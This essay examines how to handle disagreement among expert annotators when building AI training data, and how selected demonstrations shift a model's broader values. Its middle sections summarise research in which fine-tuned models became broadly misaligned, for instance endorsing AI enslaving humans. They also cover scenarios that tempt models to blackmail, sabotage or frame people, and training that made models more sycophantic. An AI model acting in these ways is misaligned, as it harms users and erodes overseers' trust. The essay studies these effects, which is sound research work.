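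The developer must also choose how to combine the jurors' scores. Suppose three jurors give one reply scores of 4, 4 and 2, and all give a compromise reply a 3. The first reply has the higher average (3.33 against 3), but the compromise has the higher minimum (3 against 2), so a rule that protects the least satisfied juror would select it. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas that range between these two rules. Jury learning postpones the choice between experts until someone uses the system, and that person can pick a jury to get a particular result.

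The jury's verdict means little unless the model predicts the jurors' scores accurately. If it predicts C's scores badly, putting more jurors like C on the panel doesn't give C's view more influence. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, jury learning was often the second-best method, but it was much worse than others on the toxicity ratings.

### Perspectival homogenization

Fazelpour and Fleisher make the fullest argument for preserving disagreement. They call it "perspectival homogenization" when part of an AI system's development excludes or weakens relevant disagreement without good reason. This can happen when labels are combined, since a majority vote can exclude a view and an average can weaken it. It can also happen earlier, when a builder chooses whom to ask, or later, when the documentation includes only the final labels.

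They consider this both an ethical and an epistemic risk because it affects how people are treated and how accurate the system is. Some moderation systems, for instance, wrongly label posts in African American English as toxic, and these errors mainly affect one group. If the annotators who could have recognised the error were in the minority, a majority vote would have discarded their knowledge and the protection it offered that group.

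Fazelpour and Fleisher want builders to deal with the problem at each stage rather than wait to see whether the finished system does harm. The people who assemble a dataset often don't control the model another team trains on it, but they do decide whether C's reply stays in the file.

Fazelpour and Fleisher also argue that, contrary to a common assumption, disagreement matters for objective questions as well as subjective ones. People with different backgrounds may notice different things in the same case, and someone who expects to be contradicted has more reason to look for evidence. Disagreement among competent people is itself evidence that should make everyone less confident. These benefits are most likely when a task is complex or uncertain, or requires local knowledge. They give clinical labelling and the search for security flaws as examples. Diversity may add little in routine tasks.

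Not every minority view deserves to be kept, however. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend asking annotators for justifications, so that a view based on poor evidence or a fallacy gets less weight. A developer who has only the three replies can't tell why C insists on disclaimers. C may have treated several patients who had mistaken a chatbot for a clinician, and so may know something the other psychiatrists don't. Or C may have misremembered a professional rule, in which case the developer should correct the reply.

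For the same reason, a builder can gain only so much by storing separate replies. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that many of the benefits come from people responding to each other rather than from collecting their judgements in isolation. The retina specialists, for example, pointed out lesions that their colleagues had overlooked. The builder may do best to let experts exchange reasons first and then keep whatever disagreement remains, though discussion can also produce the conformity that the sleep technologists showed.

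In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on whether disagreement is useful for training. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate model replies, and most replies had two or more raters. They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used them to train seven models by preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another.

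| How they handled disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Kept only the first rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal. But averaging did almost as well, with no clear difference between the two, even though it also removes the dissenting ratings. The benefit may come from retaining how strongly people felt, which a majority vote discards. The poor result for unanimous cases is also hard to interpret, because raters disagreed about 85% of the replies and dropping those would leave very little data.

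The experiment supports keeping detailed ratings, but its raters were members of the public, and everyone could agree that less toxicity was better. It therefore gives less guidance on a dispute like A's and C's, where the two want different things from the model and it has no tag to tell them apart.

### When to preserve the disagreement

Preserving disagreement makes the most sense when qualified experts still differ after a builder has corrected errors and supplied missing facts. A disputed dose or a misquoted statute needs checking, because a model that can be steered to the wrong dose is worse than one that always gives the right dose.

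A reply that sets out the experts' positions is usually best for decisions that belong to the user, such as whether to continue a burdensome treatment. Tags suit professionals who know which approach they want. A lawyer might ask for cautious advice on one contract and a more commercial view of another. An oncologist might want a model that requires the patient's treatment history before answering, as Oncologist A did, or one that gives a provisional answer without it.

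The assistant needs a single standard for emergencies, but the developer can set one without deleting the other replies. It can fix the tag to A's standard for every message from someone who may be in danger, test that version thoroughly, and keep C's replies and reasons in the file. If it later finds that distressed users are mistaking the assistant for a clinician, it can test the version that follows C's tag without asking the psychiatrists to write new replies.

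## How the chosen demonstrations shape a model's wider values

Fine-tuning a model on replies to people who feel hopeless changes the same weights that produce its answers about contracts, vaccines and immigration. A developer who settles a few hundred disputed cases about disclaimers in those replies could therefore unintentionally change how the model behaves on subjects that none of the experts discussed.

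### What counts as a model's values

A model's values here are consistent patterns in what it recommends, prioritises and refuses. This definition concerns behaviour, so it doesn't require a model to believe or want anything. For example, a model has a value in this sense if it points out its limits whenever a user might mistake it for a professional, whether the subject is medicine, law or money. A single disclaimer would not be enough to establish such a pattern.

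Researchers measure these patterns in several ways. For recommendations, *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) asks a model questions such as whether a country should stop immigration. Each answer is classified as supportive, neutral or opposed, and the results are averaged over all the questions on a topic. For refusals, researchers count how many harmful requests a model turns down.

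For priorities, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, use scenarios in which two values favour different actions. If a is a model's average score for acting on a value before training, and a′ is its score afterwards, then

change = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, or (a′ − a) / a if it falls

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the gap to 1, so the change is 0.5. A change of −1 means the model never acts on the value any more.

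### How values change during training

Bhatia and colleagues followed Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion through training. They fine-tuned each model on WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, or on Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. At regular intervals, each model answered each of 550 questions on 11 topics five times, and GPT-4o classified the stances in the answers.

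On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Each dataset moved the model toward the stance most common among its examples close to the test questions, which were 72.3% neutral in WildChat and 67% supportive in Alpaca. The datasets' builders had wanted only to teach models to follow instructions.

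The researchers then applied preference training with two popular datasets and concluded that it rarely changes the values that supervised fine-tuning has set. Their figures don't fit this conclusion perfectly. On climate change, one preference method raised support by 0.27 and another by 0.20, which is more than Alpaca had moved the Llama model on immigration.

Preference training may have a small effect because the two replies in a typical pair differ more in style than in stance. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. When they trained the smaller Llama model to prefer the supportive replies, support on immigration rose by 0.53 with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and by 0.15 with a related method, SIMPO. It did not rise with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which penalises the model for moving away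 from its fine-tuned version.

A disputed case provides this kind of contrast. The main difference between Psychiatrist A's reply and C's is the disclaimer. If a developer marks the reply like A's as better in a few hundred such pairs, they could affect the model's values more than their number suggests.

### What 164 demonstrations changed

Most demonstrations don't reveal which standard their author follows. A, B and C would probably give much the same advice about a mild headache. Their standards lead to different advice only in the disputed cases, so those cases may determine which standard the model follows in new situations.

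*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with this structure, in which a model assigns ships to trade routes in an invented world. The model first read many documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter even when that costs more. It then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that put profit above the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

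The reverse experiment had a smaller but still large effect. A model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time, and that fell to 46% when the same number of demonstrations favoured the charter. Both motives became weaker in another version, where 10% of the demonstrations favoured each motive and the rest fitted both. A model trained on A's and C's replies together is in roughly that position.

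In conversation, the model with the 164 replacements still endorsed the charter about as often as the model without them. A developer who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

The test cases were similar to the training cases because both involved assigning ships, so the experiment shows that a few cases can decide a model's framework within one task, but not that the framework will spread to other tasks. The experiment also used a fictional world, whereas a model has already been trained on a great deal of text about real medicine before any psychiatrist writes for it, so its habits there may be harder to override.

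### How far narrow training spreads

The best-known evidence that training on one subject can change a model's behavior on distant ones comes from deliberately bad data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, work first released in February 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, for example claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%, and other researchers found rates of up to 40% after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

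The effect varies by prompt. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the internal activations that new prompts and training prompts produced in the original model. The less a prompt resembled the training data, the less harmful the trained model's answer was, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format without changing the content cut the effect by about half. If well-meant data behave the same way, a psychiatrist's replies should have the most influence on other requests for personal advice and the least on code.

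Expert demonstrations are not meant to harm anyone, which limits how far these findings apply. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares fine-tuning on risky and on prudent financial advice. Relative to prudent advice, risky advice raised a measure of self-interest by 41 percentage points on a Llama model and by 6 on a Qwen model. Training on prudent advice did not change that measure, but it lowered the Llama model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, but the result matches earlier findings that harmless training data can weaken refusals.

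Occasional expert errors are also unlikely to make a model malicious, though it would still learn the errors themselves, such as a wrong drug dose. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) varies the share of wrong answers in training data. In finance, health and law, models became noticeably less moral only when more than three quarters of the answers were wrong.

An experiment on economics is the closest parallel to a panel drawn from one school of thought. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on economics answers that were factually defensible but leaned left or right. Its answers then shifted in the same political direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Training on practical material about workplace policy and personal finance had similar effects, which persisted when the researchers mixed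 in generic data. The model's math score stayed within a percentage point of the original, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed the change.

For a builder who selects one expert, the economics result is stronger evidence than the insecure code result, because nothing in the economics data was false or malicious. But political opinions tend to go together, and models have read millions of texts that reflect this pattern. A preference for disclaimers may not be tied to other views in the same way, and if it isn't, training a model on it would affect fewer of the model's other views.

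The tone of demonstrations can also affect a model's wider behavior. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models made more errors and agreed with users more readily after training on existing replies that had been rewritten to be warmer, with instructions to preserve every fact. A builder who selected A for a view about disclaimers would also be selecting A's warmth.

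Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, found a similar pattern across 15 values, from honesty to humour. They used preference training on eight open models, and every value made the models more validating. Positive values such as empathy and honesty raised refusals of harmful requests, while creativity lowered them even more than violence or deception did. However, the researchers also prompted the models to express the value. In models that had already been fine-tuned, training alone raised the share of answers expressing the value from about 3% to about 4%, so the prompt may account for much of these side effects.

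A builder can't easily predict which other values will change when a model is trained on one. Liu and colleagues trained models on each of 49 values and tested them on 66, all drawn from Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted how training on one would affect the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied the two values was a better predictor (0.45). *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment that changed a model's political answers in ways the authors could not explain.

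Training more gently doesn't seem to avoid the problem. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that how strongly a model learns a behaviour in one subject predicts how much it shows that behaviour in another. The relationship stayed much the same across model families, sizes and common training settings. Settings that reduced the spread generally also made the model learn the intended behaviour less well.

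### Training on one ethical school

Some researchers have trained models on a single moral theory and then tested them in other areas. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral-7B that would help with almost anything. They had a larger model rewrite that version's answers to harmful requests under one of four sets of principles: consequentialist, deontological, virtue-ethical, or "subordinate", which puts human authority first. They trained each new model on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. In the narrow versions, all 500 rewritten answers concerned either harassment or illegal acts.

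The researchers then asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements about ethics. One statement supported "always following a precise set of rules or moral law", even where breaking the rules would do less harm. Models trained on consequentialist answers moved toward utilitarian statements and away from deontological ones, and models trained on deontological answers did the opposite. These shifts occurred even when all the models' safety examples were about harassment or illegal acts.

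The results for the other two schools were less clear. The original model already agreed with most statements from virtue ethics, so training could not increase its agreement much. The subordinate models also adopted their expected views less reliably.

Refusing to help a harasser is the right response under all four sets of principles. The models therefore had to learn the theory from the explanations given for refusing, much as a model might learn C's framework from replies whose practical advice matches A's. But the answers were written by a language model, not ethicists, and a model that agrees with a statement may not act on it.

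*MoralReason* (2025) tests decisions instead of statements, but it trains the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers, rather than with demonstrations. Training toward utilitarian decisions raised the model's score on unfamiliar cases from 0.207 to 0.964. Training toward deontological decisions raised the corresponding score from 0.207 to 0.657, and virtue ethics was harder to teach. The prompts did not mention any ethical theory. Together, the two studies suggest that a dataset written by ethicists from one school would teach a model more than their verdicts, and that some schools would carry over better than others.

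### Answers with and without reasons

Demonstrations that explain the reasons for the right behaviour seem to generalise better than demonstrations that only show it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. After the researchers trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, the rate fell only to 15%.

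The researchers then produced new replies under an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved as well in these replies as in the earlier ones, but explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on the new replies reduced the rate to about 3%.

In a third dataset, which had no such scenarios, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave thoughtful replies. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the scenarios with reasons. Much depended on a last step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to follow Anthropic's principles more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

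The added instruction may have changed the replies in other ways, for example by making them more cautious, so the reasons may not account for the whole effect. Because hardly anyone defends blackmail, the experiment also doesn't show what effect reasons have when experts disagree. Betley and colleagues provide some independent support for the role of reasons, since the apparent purpose of an answer affected what their model learned from it. When users in their training data explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, the same code did not make the model broadly misaligned.

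However, giving a model reasons does not replace giving it examples. The charter that Baines and colleagues used had seven clauses, and in one experiment the final demonstrations covered only five. Reading about the charter beforehand raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The improvement shrank when the researchers removed examples of those two clauses from the reading and left only descriptions.

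A reply could explain C's disclaimer by saying, "I'm an AI, so I can't tell how much danger you're in, and someone who can see you needs to." A model trained on that reply could apply the same reason when a user mentions chest pain or a violent partner. If the reply said only "I am not a professional", the model might learn just to repeat that phrase in response to sad messages. If so, including reasons makes the choice of expert matter more, because the chosen expert's framework would affect the model's replies in more situations.

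### What later training does to the demonstrations

Developers rarely stop after supervised fine-tuning. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores each against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer usually limits how far the model may move from its fine-tuned version. With a penalty of strength β on that movement, as in the form of PPO that Bhatia and colleagues describe, the ideal result is

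new odds = old odds × exp(difference in score / β)

Suppose the rubric gives one extra point for stating that the assistant is an AI. The table shows how often the model would include that disclaimer after this training.

| Share of replies with a disclaimer after fine-tuning | Strong penalty (β = 2) | Medium (β = 0.5) | Weak (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 (trained on all three psychiatrists) | 45% | 79% | Almost 100% |
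| 1 in 1,000 (trained on A alone) | 0.2% | 0.7% | 96% |

With a weak penalty, the rubric's author decides and the demonstrations hardly matter, but a stronger penalty preserves much of their influence. They may matter more in practice than the formula suggests, because training can only reward answers that the model writes. If the model adds a disclaimer to one in 1,000 replies, eight answers to a prompt have less than a 1% chance of including one.

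The same question applies to who writes the rubric. If C writes it, C can undo a decision that an adjudicator made in A's favour. If the rubric omits contested criteria, which MoReBench tried to do, the difference in score is zero and the demonstrations settle the dispute by default, unless another criterion indirectly favours one side. For example, a criterion that rewards brevity would count against disclaimers without mentioning them.

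Experiments with real models give mixed results. Baines and colleagues replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in one version of their ship experiment. With demonstrations, reading the charter had raised charter-following by 34 percentage points. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was 8 points, and all the models mostly chose profit. When the model was allowed to reason first, its reasoning often covered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them, but it still chose profit. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents and demonstrations persisted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness, but this later training rewarded behaviour that the earlier training had already encouraged.

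### How much demonstrations still matter

Recent evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning still has a large effect on a model's behaviour. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and applied supervised fine-tuning but none of the later training stages. The resulting models behaved very similarly to the released ones on ethical dilemmas, refusals, cheating on programming tasks and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The team had not expected this, and warns that it may not be true of other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

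The comparison can't separate the effects of fine-tuning and pre-training, since every model had both. It also doesn't show that experts wrote the demonstrations that mattered, because Claude wrote and revised the advice in Kutasov and colleagues' dataset, using principles set out by Anthropic. When a model drafts the demonstrations, experts may have more influence by shaping the standard it follows than by writing replies themselves.

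In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reports that filtering out examples that display an undesirable trait often fails to remove the trait from the trained model. So a builder who deletes C's replies from a dataset can't assume that the model will have none of C's habits.

### The experiment that would compare the methods

No published study appears to have compared averaging, selection and adjudication on the same expert demonstrations and then measured the resulting models' wider values. Ali and colleagues compared ways of combining ratings, but their raters were members of the public and they mainly measured toxicity. A study that fills this gap is feasible but would be fairly expensive.

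Three psychiatrists would each answer the same 600 messages without seeing one another's replies, which would take 600 hours in total at 20 minutes a reply. They would then correct their own slips, and other clinicians would identify the messages on which the replies still differed in substance. For each remaining message, every version of the dataset would contain the same reply, so the versions would differ only on disputed cases.

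| Method | Reply to each disputed message | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | One of the three, chosen afresh on each pass through the data | 1 |
| Selection | Always the same psychiatrist's | 3, one for each psychiatrist |
| Adjudication | The one that a further psychiatrist prefers | 3, with different adjudicators |
| Panel | A new reply that a panel agrees on | 2, with different panels |
| Dropping | None; extra undisputed messages take their place | 1 |

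The researchers need to repeat selection and adjudication with different people. If the models produced by two adjudicators differ more from each other than adjudicated models differ from averaged ones, the choice of person matters more than the choice of method. Another version of the dataset should add only C's disclaimer to A's replies, because C's replies may also be colder or longer than A's. The researchers should also make two copies of each dataset, one with the experts' reasons and one without.

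The experiment would train the same starting model several times on each dataset, since results vary from run to run. The tests should begin with new messages from distressed users and move gradually further from that subject, to general medicine, then law and finance, then scenarios in which two values conflict, and finally harmful requests. Clinicians and lawyers should judge a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. With about 370 messages per model, the tests would detect a rise in the share of answers with disclaimers from 33% to 43% four times out of five, not counting the variation between runs.

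Finally, the researchers would put every model through the same preference training and then the same rubric-based reinforcement learning, repeating the tests after each stage. They should use one rubric that rewards disclaimers, one that penalises them and one that ignores them. If the models still differed under the first two rubrics, the effect of the experts' demonstrations would have persisted despite a developer's attempt to override it.
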